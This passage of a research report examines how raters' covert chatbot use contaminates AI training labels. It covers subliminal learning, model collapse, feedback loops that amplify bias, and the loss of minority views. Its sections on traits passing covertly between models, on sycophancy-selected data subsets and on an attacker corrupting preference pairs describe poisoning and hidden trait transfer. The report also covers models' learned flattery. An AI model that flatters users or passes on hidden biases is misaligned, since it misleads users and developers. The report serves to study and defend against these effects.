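A teacher model's preference passes to a student mainly when both share the same base model, the network before researchers alter it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same base model learns to imitate those numbers partly by shifting its own activity in that direction, which also represents the animal in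 its network. Other networks represent the animal differently, so training on the numbers doesn't shift them towards it.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it occurred when they fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network, but disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. In one test, the student's preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the opening instructions matched those in training, but only to about 13% when the researchers left them out. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes that LoRA is necessary. Its method trains a signal for the bias and inserts it into the teacher's internal activity, which may explain part of the disagreement.

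Preference labels can also carry such traits, at least in the laboratory. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a neutral student model write number sequences and a judge with the same base model choose between them. They told the judge in its instructions that it loved a particular animal. Training the student on the judge's choices raised its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed choices lowered it. But the researchers calculated each choice by subtracting a neutral copy's score from the judge's, which removed nearly everything except the effect of loving the animal. A label from an ordinary chatbot would mostly reflect other things. The researchers ran only preliminary tests with judges that answered in text, as a rater's chatbot does.

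In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small students, with one to two billion parameters, to write lists of numbers or invented words, and rewarded them with the full score from a judge that preferred one animal. The preference reached the student in 18 of the 46 combinations they could test. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the animals the student named shifted in only two combinations. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model from the student's own family.

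They also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, they found an effect in six of 12 combinations, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's trait. A developer therefore cannot assume that a trained model will come to resemble the chatbot its raters used.

A shared base model matters less when the training data is ordinary text. The planted biases in the previous section passed between different companies' models through short answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes something similar for preference labels. Researchers took 740,000 existing preference pairs and kept the 25,000 whose preferred answers scored highest under a model instructed to be sycophantic, relative to the same model without those instructions. Such subsets can pass a trait on to students built on different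 models, even though no labels were changed. Copying from a chatbot also fills a dataset with choices the chatbot favors, but much less selectively, since these researchers kept only the most extreme 3%.

Subliminal learning in the strict sense should concern a developer mainly when raters use the developer's own chatbot, for example when a contractor rating OpenAI's models consults ChatGPT. Even then, the chatbot and the model being trained may not share a base model. The measured effects of subliminal learning are also weaker and less reliable than chatbots' bias toward flattery, which can reach the trained model without a shared base model.

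### Human raters are biased too

Human raters can pass on biases of their own, so one could object that it's unfair to compare chatbots with an ideal rater, and that a few copied labels make little difference. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled, when only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy in trained models to raters who reward agreement, perhaps because it seems kinder or because the raters share the user's mistake, and regard their results as support for replacing human raters with rules or AI feedback.

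The size of the biases also matters. In the experiment, people had almost no preference for or against flattery, while chatbots had a strong one. Averaged over all five features, people leaned slightly against the feature. But reward models' preference for list formatting was about as strong as people's, so there was little extra bias on that feature.

Whether the biases point the same way matters at least as much. Personal biases can cancel out when they point in opposite directions, but raters who copy one chatbot all lean the same way. In the example with two answers at the start, 30% of raters could instead have personal biases as strong as the chatbot's, but in different directions. If half of them chose the flattering answer 90% of the time and the other half never chose it, together they would choose it 45% of the time. Unbiased raters choose it equally often, so the labels wouldn't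 shift.

Human biases can be correlated too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often work for the same few suppliers, under the same conditions. They use a formula from survey statistics in which n raters with a correlation of ρ between them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among real raters. If everyone in each group copied from one chatbot that always gave the same answer, the correlation would be 1 and the 1,000 raters would be equivalent to five. Correlation makes the labels less informative, but it doesn't by itself change the size of the shift, which depends only on how many labels the bias affects and how strongly.

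Unaided human labels are not a neutral standard, and copying a chatbot's choices could sometimes improve them. If people chose the flattering answer 60% of the time and a better chatbot chose it 30% of the time, copying 30% of the labels from the chatbot would lower the flattering answer's share to 51%. A developer that wanted this improvement could get it more reliably from AI feedback.

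## The feedback loop when models help write their own training data

A bias that enters a model through labels that raters copied from a chatbot can reappear in the labels used to train the next model. Suppose a company releases a chatbot and some of the company's raters secretly use it at work. The company trains its next model on their data, and the raters switch to that model when it is released. Each model then learns partly from the previous one, although the company paid for human judgement. The loop can also run through several companies, if raters at one use chatbots made by another. If the raters' chatbot never learns from contaminated data, there is no loop, and its bias enters each new model at the same strength.

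Model output can re-enter training as text or as preference labels. When raters paste in example answers or summaries written by a chatbot, the next model learns to imitate the chatbot's writing, and unusual content can disappear over several rounds. Raters may also copy a chatbot's preferences, which trains the next model to write the kind of answer the chatbot picks and can make a bias grow with each round. Researchers have mostly studied these loops in text and images collected from the web, so their results may not fully apply to paid raters.

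### How rare content disappears from text

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that a mean and a variance (a measure of spread) describe completely. Take n samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, take n samples from the new curve, and repeat. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow:

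expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100 samples per round, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99^100). With a million samples, 99.99% would remain.

Rare content disappears first. If one answer in 1,000 contains an unusual view, a set of 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of not including it. A model that reproduces that set exactly will never produce the view, and neither will any later model trained only on its output.

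*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought this problem, called model collapse, to wide attention. The paper defines early collapse as the loss of rare content, and late collapse as the stage when a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data. It also proves that the variance in the normal-distribution example goes to zero even with a formula that corrects for the narrowing, because random errors still compound.

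They also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations predicted real text noticeably worse when they saw none of the original data, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

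### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most early experiments, researchers discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each model's output to the existing data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. Test error rose from one generation to the next when model-written stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. Models trained on a growing set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the dataset doesn't explain the difference.

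The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the fixed original dataset that protected the models didn't have to be written by humans. The protection was incomplete for images. In a test with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

The same researchers analysed a simple linear model to show where the difference comes from. Each round of training adds error, and the amount depends on how much the new output is diluted. The table gives the approximate total error, counting the first model's error as 1.

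| Training data in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New model output only, same amount each round | 1 | 100 |
| New model output only, growing amount | 1/i | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all model output so far | 1/i² | 1.6 |

The totals for the first two methods grow without limit. With accumulation, the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, which gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. This works without separating real data from synthetic data, as long as all of it stays in the training set.

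By 2025 the dispute was partly about what "model collapse" meant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and his colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that model output will completely replace older web data, since the older data stays online after a model is trained. They expect models to lose some rare content but not to decline catastrophically, and say that nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly.

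*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a more pessimistic result. When as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the dataset can stop improving the model. This is compatible with the result on accumulation, because an error can stay below a ceiling without falling. A developer who pays for more human data wants the error to fall, so the definition of collapse in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) fits this case well. Under that definition, a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

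Researchers were still arguing in late 2026 about how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) puts the requirement higher than earlier work had implied. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, are more optimistic, and their set-up is the closest to hidden contamination. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model, and the next model trains on all the data so far, with no labels to show which samples are real. They proved that the estimates still converge on the truth as long as a fixed share of each batch, however small, is real. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough.

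Convergence can be very slow, though. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves about as fast as it would with purely real data, so halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. Above one half, progress slows, and at 90% synthetic, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data.

Developers may be more likely to replace old data from paid raters than old web data. A developer can keep its old web text indefinitely, but it has reasons to stop using old example answers once newer models write better ones, and old preference labels compare answers from earlier models. If each new model learns only from freshly collected feedback, a clean archive from 2021 gives little protection against the feedback loop.

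### How a bias builds up through labels

With a million samples, the narrowing in the normal-distribution example hardly matters, but a bias in copied labels is no smaller. A simple model shows how far that bias can build up.

Let x be the current model's tilt towards some trait, such as flattery, compared with what people want, so that people's own tilt is 0. A share p of the labels comes from the current model, and the rest come from unaided people. Copied labels carry the model's tilt plus an extra amount b, perhaps because the model rewards flattery in other answers more than it flatters users itself. If the next model's tilt equals the average tilt of the labels, then

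x_next = p(x + b)

With p = 0.3 and no tilt at the start, the next three models have tilts of 0.3b, 0.39b and about 0.42b. The tilt stops growing when x_next equals x, which happens at

x = pb / (1 − p)

| Contamination rate p | Tilt after one round | Final tilt | Rounds to get 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3b | 0.43b | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5b | b | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9b | 9b | 22 |

At a contamination rate of about a third, the lower estimate for summary writing in 2023, the loop is a modest problem, raising the tilt from 0.33b after one round to 0.5b eventually. It becomes serious when people supply only a small share of the labels, because only their labels counteract the tilt.

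These figures assume that p and b stay constant, that raters always use the latest model, and that training passes on the labels' tilt at its original strength. The last assumption is probably too optimistic, because optimising against a reward model can amplify a bias in the labels, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn. If training doubles the labels' tilt, the final tilt at p = 0.3 is 1.5b instead of 0.43b, and at p = 0.5 the tilt keeps growing. Real traits have a limit (a model can't flatter users in more than 100% of its answers), and a developer might notice and intervene well before a trait reaches it.

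In the model, the developer also discards old labels. Keeping them slows the build-up of bias but doesn't change its final level, because any clean early batch becomes a shrinking share of the total. Keeping old labels therefore protects less against a steady bias than against random error.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) derived a similar but more general limit in *Data Feedback Loops*, before ChatGPT existed. Suppose that in each round people label m new items, the current model labels k, and training adds at most δ to the data's existing bias. They proved that the total bias never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. Since p is k/(m + k), this limit equals δ/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, it is ten times the most bias that a single round of training can add.

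The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, who can't be told apart from the pictures. A model that always gives the most likely label calls every woman a nurse, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" makes more mistakes but preserves the proportions. In their experiments on continuing toxic prompts, toxicity and repetition grew in the loop, but much less when the model sampled its text at random than when it searched for the most likely text.

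A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better usually gets its single best guess. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question and the chatbot always picks the majority's favourite. If raters copy the chatbot's choice for 30% of the labels, that answer's share rises to 72%. The labels then overstate how many people prefer that answer, even though the chatbot correctly identified the majority's preference.

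### If people's views follow the models

People's own preferences have a tilt of 0 in this model, which gives each new generation a fixed point to return to. Experiments with writing assistants suggest that people's views can move towards a model's. Suppose that in each round people's tilt, h, moves a tenth of the way towards the current model's:

x_next = p(x + b) + (1 − p)h

h_next = 0.9h + 0.1x

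These two equations have no equilibrium. People's views stop moving only if their tilt equals the model's, and even then the copied labels push the next model further by pb. With p = 0.3, people and models eventually drift together by about 0.04b per round, with a constant gap of about 0.38b between them. That gap would be 0.43b if people's views never moved. A developer who checked each model against current opinion would find a small, steady difference but no sign of the drift.

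The drift in what people want stops if something else pulls them back. If their original views pull them as strongly as the model does, the model's tilt settles at 0.86b, twice its value when opinions don't drift. The drift isn't necessarily an error, since people may have good reasons for changing their minds. But a developer who has only current opinion to compare with can't tell whether people changed their minds after careful thought or picked up the views of its earlier models.

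*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this loop in which users' preferences also change. In each round, a model produces several candidates, users pick the one they like, the next model trains on the picks, and users' preferences shift towards the new model's output. Without outside data, a kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over completely and users come to prefer it, so the outcome depends on the starting point. Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference set makes the system settle at a single outcome wherever it starts. Experiments with image models and GPT-2 agreed with the theory. The reference set has this effect because it doesn't change, so new labels from people whose preferences have shifted would not be a substitute.

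Evidence that such a loop already operates is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the range of concepts in real users' messages to ChatGPT narrowed, and stayed narrower, after the release of new GPT versions, and presents this as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. The change could also reflect a shift in who was using the chatbot or what they used it for.

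### Choosing among a model's outputs

Before developers train on model output, a person, a reward model or a program usually picks out the better examples. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which each new model trains only on such picks. They assumed that people choose among candidates by the Bradley-Terry rule, extended to more than two options. Under this assumption, the average score of the outputs rises towards the highest that the original model could reach, and the differences in score between outputs vanish. With very many candidates per choice, t rounds amount to RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model, so the penalty weakens with every round.

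Suppose a model writes two kinds of story, A and B, equally often, and people shown one of each choose A 60% of the time. If people choose between two stories at a time, a quarter of the pairs contain only A and half are mixed, so A's share of the choices is 25% + 50% × 60% = 55%. The next model, trained on those choices, writes A 55% of the time, and after ten rounds the figure is 89%. People would still choose B in 40% of mixed pairs, but the model now writes it only 11% of the time.

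Copying a chatbot's picks can change which story wins. If 30% of the picks come from a chatbot that always picks B, A wins only 42% of the pairs containing both stories, and its share falls to 16% after ten rounds. Selection corrects a model's drift when the people selecting know or want something the model doesn't already reflect, but it reinforces the model's existing bias when they let the model choose.

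In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied retraining on synthetic data when an outside verifier accepts or rejects each example. Filtering makes the estimates less noisy but can introduce the verifier's bias. In their linear model, training on the accepted examples can improve the model at first, but over time it converges to the verifier's own estimate, so the gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to. In one experiment, they trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The final model's digits were about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 originals. Without the filter, the output degraded badly.

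Verifying synthetic data can greatly improve the models trained on it. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unverified synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the generator was trained on only a fiftieth as much data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

Developers often rely on raters to verify synthetic data, so raters' covert chatbot use weakens that safeguard. Adding fresh real data may not repair the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that mixing in a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model when an attacker corrupted the preferences on 20% of pairs. An attacker chooses the most damaging pairs, so raters who simply copy a chatbot's answers should do less harm at the same rate. Ferbach and colleagues found real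 data more helpful when the selection was honest. The model then stayed within a bounded distance of the original data while its scores still improved.

Even honest human selection of training data can backfire when models learn from each other. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, modelled two systems that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's. With enough real data, both systems stabilise. But increasing one model's share of human-selected data can make it fit its users' preferences less well in the long run, because the selection also changes what the other model learns, and that model's output feeds back into the first model's training. For a model trained in isolation, more selection always helped.

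### Why models have kept improving

Language models have improved greatly since 2023 while training on more and more synthetic data. This contradicts the crudest forecast, that training on model output would soon make new models useless. The more careful theory would predict this result, because developers keep their old data, collect new human data, and filter what models write.

The kind of synthetic text also matters. In the experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covered a single round of training, mixing natural text with model-rephrased text helped substantially. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, with patterns resembling model collapse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. A rephrased passage still takes its content from a person. Chatbot answers that raters paste in are more like the textbook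 material, though the experiments didn't test such answers.

When a program checks a model's answers to set the reward, raters can't contaminate the check. The program doesn't reward the chatbot's style, and it applies the same standard to every generation of models. However, it keeps only correctness from drifting, and only on tasks that a program can check. It doesn't correct style, so a model can learn to solve harder problems each year and still open every solution by praising the question.

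Progress on benchmarks is therefore good evidence that models are not collapsing in general, but only weak evidence about whether their tone or opinions have become skewed. Developers still rely heavily on human judgments of those traits. No published study has followed labels that annotators covertly copied from a model through several generations of a commercial model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

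Developers have long tried to keep their own models' output out of their training data when they could recognise it. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began marking the company's machine translations because they worried that their translation model was learning from its own output online. A developer can easily recognise synthetic data that it ordered itself, so it can limit that data's share of the training set, train one model with the data and one without, and remove the data if it does harm.

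The supposedly human data used to stabilise the loop contains hidden model output. A developer that adds fresh human data therefore also adds more of the model's own output, and one that checks synthetic text against human text is partly comparing the model with itself. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting synthetic data can improve accuracy substantially when most of each batch is synthetic, which is also when a developer has the least human data to spare.

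A modest rate of covert copying matters much more to a developer that already relies on AI feedback. Suppose a developer takes 60% of its labels from its own model and buys the other 40% from people. In the simple model of the loop, the final tilt is 1.5b (0.6/0.4) if no raters copy. If raters use the developer's model for 30% of the labels they sell, its true share rises to 72% and the final tilt to about 2.6b. The same 30% would produce a tilt of only 0.43b at a company that bought all its labels from people.

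## Loss of diversity in answers and opinions

Copying from a chatbot can damage a dataset even if it leaves averages unchanged and only one generation of models trains on the result. A chatbot tends to give the same few answers where people answering for themselves would give many, so each copied answer makes the data more uniform, however good the answer is. The data may lose variety in wording, in content, or in the people whose views it contains.

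### Wording, content and people

Suppose an AI developer asks ten residents what a city should do with an empty lot. Four want a playground, three want a garden, two want a car park and one wants it left alone. If all ten have a chatbot polish their answers, the texts will sound alike but will still contain all four proposals. If they ask the chatbot for an idea and put it in their own words, the texts may sound different even though nine propose a playground. If a chatbot writes all ten answers and happens to match the original split, the content is as varied as before, but the data no longer contains any resident's view.

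ROUGE-L, a common measure of how similar the wording of two texts is, is based on the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "The vaccine did not cause autism" and "the vaccine does not seem to cause autism" share five words in order. The sentences have six and eight words, so the score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 8), or 71%.

To measure content, someone first has to sort the answers by idea. If a share s_i of the answers contains idea i, the effective number of ideas is

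D = exp(−Σ s_i × ln s_i)

This equals 4 when four ideas are equally common and 1 when everyone has the same idea. It is about 3.6 for the residents' own proposals and falls to about 1.4 when nine proposals are for playgrounds and one is for a garden.

Sorting thousands of texts by hand is slow, so researchers often convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the lists are. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) uses the Vendi Score, which turns a table of these similarities into an effective number of texts. The score is calculated by dividing the table's eigenvalues by the number of texts and using the results in place of the shares in the formula above. For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the results are 0.9 and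 0.1, so the pair counts as about 1.4 distinct texts.

To find out whose views a set of answers contains, which can't be calculated from the texts alone, a developer has to know who answered and compare each group's share of the data with its share of the population. The developer also has to trust that the answers came from the people who submitted them, which is harder when some of those people may have secretly used chatbots.

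### Summaries that sound alike but keep more facts

In the 720-worker experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare summaries of the same medical abstract. Summaries that their classifier attributed to a model had an average homogeneity of 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for those it attributed to people. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the classifier learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing, and texts that resemble ChatGPT's will tend to resemble each other. BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings, was also higher for the summaries attributed to a model (91.4 against 87.4).

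The model-written summaries also kept more of the abstracts' essential terms than the human-written ones did (40.1% against 31.2%). These terms described the participants, the treatment and the outcomes. Copying phrases from the abstract raises this score, and people copied more than the model did, so the measure may understate the model's advantage. A requester who reads the summaries one at a time would see an improvement, and would notice the sameness only by comparing them.

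Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot made their summaries slightly worse, lowering the retention of key terms by 5.8%, Veselovsky and colleagues report. The drop was about the same among summaries that the classifier attributed to people, so losing the chatbot's help can't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that workers who had been told not to use AI became reluctant to reuse the abstract's phrases. Neither the requests nor the obstacles to copying and pasting significantly affected how similar the summaries were to one another.

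### Survey answers and essays

Sameness matters more in answers that are supposed to express an opinion than in summaries, which have to follow their source. The 34% figure for self-reported use on Prolific, mentioned earlier, comes from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025). The paper also compared human answers from three surveys carried out before ChatGPT's release with models' answers to the same questions. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups.

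*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), the Stanford business school's account of the study, reports that the human answers contained more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A developer who collects such answers to learn what hostility looks like, or how common it is, would get data from which a model had removed much of the hostility, although a developer might prefer a chatbot that talks like the models. Xu gives the example of a workplace survey in which everyone seems to get along because a chatbot phrased the answers.

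These comparisons used answers that researchers generated with a model, so they show what happens if participants paste in a model's reply. Participants most often said they used AI to help express their thoughts, which should preserve more of their own views. Men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people new to Prolific were more likely to report using AI, so the data may lose more of some groups' views than others'.

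In an early experiment on writing with a model, Padmakumar and He (2023, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*) hired 38 writers and collected 100 argumentative essays written without help, 100 with suggestions from GPT-3, and 100 with suggestions from InstructGPT, which had further training on human feedback. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

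Only InstructGPT clearly reduced diversity. When the researchers summarized each essay as key points and grouped near-duplicates, 94.1% of the points were distinct in the unaided essays, 92.7% with GPT-3 and 87.7% with InstructGPT. The percentages depend on how similar two points must be to count as duplicates, but InstructGPT's was the lowest at every setting. The text people typed themselves was as varied as before, so the loss came from the passages InstructGPT supplied. Newer models show a similar pattern. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models with only their initial training continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than versions trained to follow instructions, which are the type raters get when they use a chatbot.

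In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested AI help with ideas separately from AI help with wording. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with AI-suggested metaphors, or with AI polishing only the explanation of a metaphor they had thought of themselves. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the centre of all the others on its topic, so a lower number means more variety.

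| Help with the metaphor | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polished the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made the metaphors more alike, while polishing had no clear effect on them. But when the researchers compared the metaphors together with their explanations, polishing made the texts more alike too. Polishing left the ideas varied but made the wording more similar, as it did for the residents who had a chatbot polish their proposals.

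Among writers who worked without AI, non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers. Among those given AI ideas, the difference was too small to detect, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to show that AI had narrowed it. Independent judges rated writers as more creative when AI supplied the idea. A data supplier that reviews each item separately would therefore tend to reward the workers who reduce the dataset's variety.

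### Whether a mix of chatbots restores variety

Raters don't all use the same chatbot, so their copied answers might still differ. How much they differ has been disputed since *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave identical mottos for a social media page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

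Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers mean little without human answers to the same requests. The original study compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two people writing on the same subject would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Some sameness remained after they allowed for this. In their own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, so the result might only show that models write as people do.

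Researchers tried to collect human answers on a crowdsourcing platform to use as a baseline, but dropped the plan because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers that volunteers had written for an open chat dataset. The models all answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than those from different people. The eight exceptions each involved at least one of two very small models whose text was often incoherent outside English.

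If some of the volunteers used a chatbot, the true human figure is even lower and the gap larger. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and people, but the researchers did not report the same check for different models. They tested only models that anyone can download, so the exact figures may not apply to the most popular chatbots.

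On these figures, replacing one chatbot with a mix of chatbots closes a little over half of the gap to human variety (0.107 of 0.200). Other tests are less encouraging. Vega-Barbas and colleagues had 16 models interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases, chosen because therapists can reasonably disagree about them. The 16 interpretations of a case were as varied as 1.69 distinct texts, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from one model. The study had no human interpretations for comparison, and all the models followed the same template, which must have made the texts more alike. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), splitting a fixed number of answers between the two most varied models gave almost the same coverage as using the best one alone, and slightly less coverage on one of three datasets.

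When people copy from different chatbots, their answers regain some variety in wording and content. The answers still don't reflect their own views, because what each person submits depends on which chatbot they used.

### A minority view among 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. Ninety prefer A and ten prefer B, perhaps because B fits their religion. In each group, 30% submit the choice of a chatbot that always picks A.

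| | Majority group | Minority group | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Copy the chatbot's choice | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Choose for themselves | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Labels for A | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| Labels for B | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Of the thirty labels that came from a chatbot, only three changed, but all three belonged to the minority, which lost 30% of its labels. Agreement between raters rose, with two randomly chosen labels matching 87% of the time instead of 82%.

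For a reward model that gives everyone equal weight, this makes little difference, since A wins either way. It matters more for methods that try to serve minorities better. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, and that a single reward signal loses minority views. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) sorts raters into groups by their choices, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to serve the worst-off group better. Seven remaining raters may be enough for this, because the method doesn't weight groups by size. But it can only protect a group that it can identify from those choices. If the dataset has one rater from a community, there is a 30% chance that this rater copies and the community's view is missing. With three such raters who decide independently,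 the chance that all of them copy is about 3%.

If every rater instead copies on 30% of the questions, the minority still has all ten members, but each appears to side with the majority on about 30% of the questions that divide the two groups. This makes the groups harder for the method to tell apart, and the minority's reward model learns a weaker preference than its members hold.

Correcting for a known contamination rate, as described earlier, gives the true minority share here (7% divided by 0.7 is 10%), but only because minority and majority raters copy equally often. If six of the ten minority raters copied and 24 of the other 90 did, the overall rate would still be 30%, but the developer would see four labels for B and estimate the minority at 5.7% (4% divided by 0.7). AI use on Prolific differs between groups, so developers can't safely assume that they copy equally often.

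Minority preferences can also be lost before any rater makes a choice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, no label can record a preference for the religious one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. The values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of the people's preferences. Four standard training methods also struggled to teach a model the missing values from an existing dataset, even though the dataset's candidate answers came from 21 models.

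Contaminated data can create the same gap when developers pay people to write prompts or example answers. Suppose 1% of people would ask about some unusual situation, such as caring for a relative with a rare disease. If people write 200 prompts, there is a 13% chance that none will include it. If a chatbot writes 30% of the prompts and never raises the situation, the chance is 25%, and if it writes 90%, the chance is 82%. Raters can't label a case that is missing from the data, and model collapse can make the gap permanent in later models.

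### When less variety does no harm

Some disagreement between raters is error. If the ten raters who chose B had misread the question, the chatbot would have corrected three mistakes. This objection holds for tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result, such as marking which sentences in a contract mention a deadline, but it is much weaker for open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each item and found that people often disagreed widely about which of two good answers was better. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that such disagreement reflects real differences in preference, and that models predict minority raters' choices badly even when they predict the majority's well. A developer can partly separate error from preference by asking the same rater the same question weeks later, because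 a mistake is less likely to recur than a real preference. This check fails if the rater asks the same chatbot both times.

When a question has one right answer, such as whether a proof is valid or what someone said in a recording, variety in the labels has no value of its own, and developers should want the labels to agree. The questions still need to vary, and the solutions may need to as well, since a model can learn from seeing two proofs of the same theorem.

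The best counterargument is that a developer can ask a model for varied answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". With this instruction, 60% of the sets of four contained a response with traditional values, compared with 15% under ordinary sampling. The models could already express the missing values but rarely did so by default. Models learned diverse preferences much better from data collected with this instruction than from the data sampled from 21 models.

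Other attempts have been less successful. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality made metaphors more varied in their embeddings and reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly raise the effective number of ideas. Dong and Yakura gave models the backgrounds of their real participants and asked them to write as those people. The most varied model reached about 75% of the unaided writers' diversity. Increasing the randomness of the output narrowed the gap further, but the only setting that raised diversity much further turned one word in seven into gibberish.

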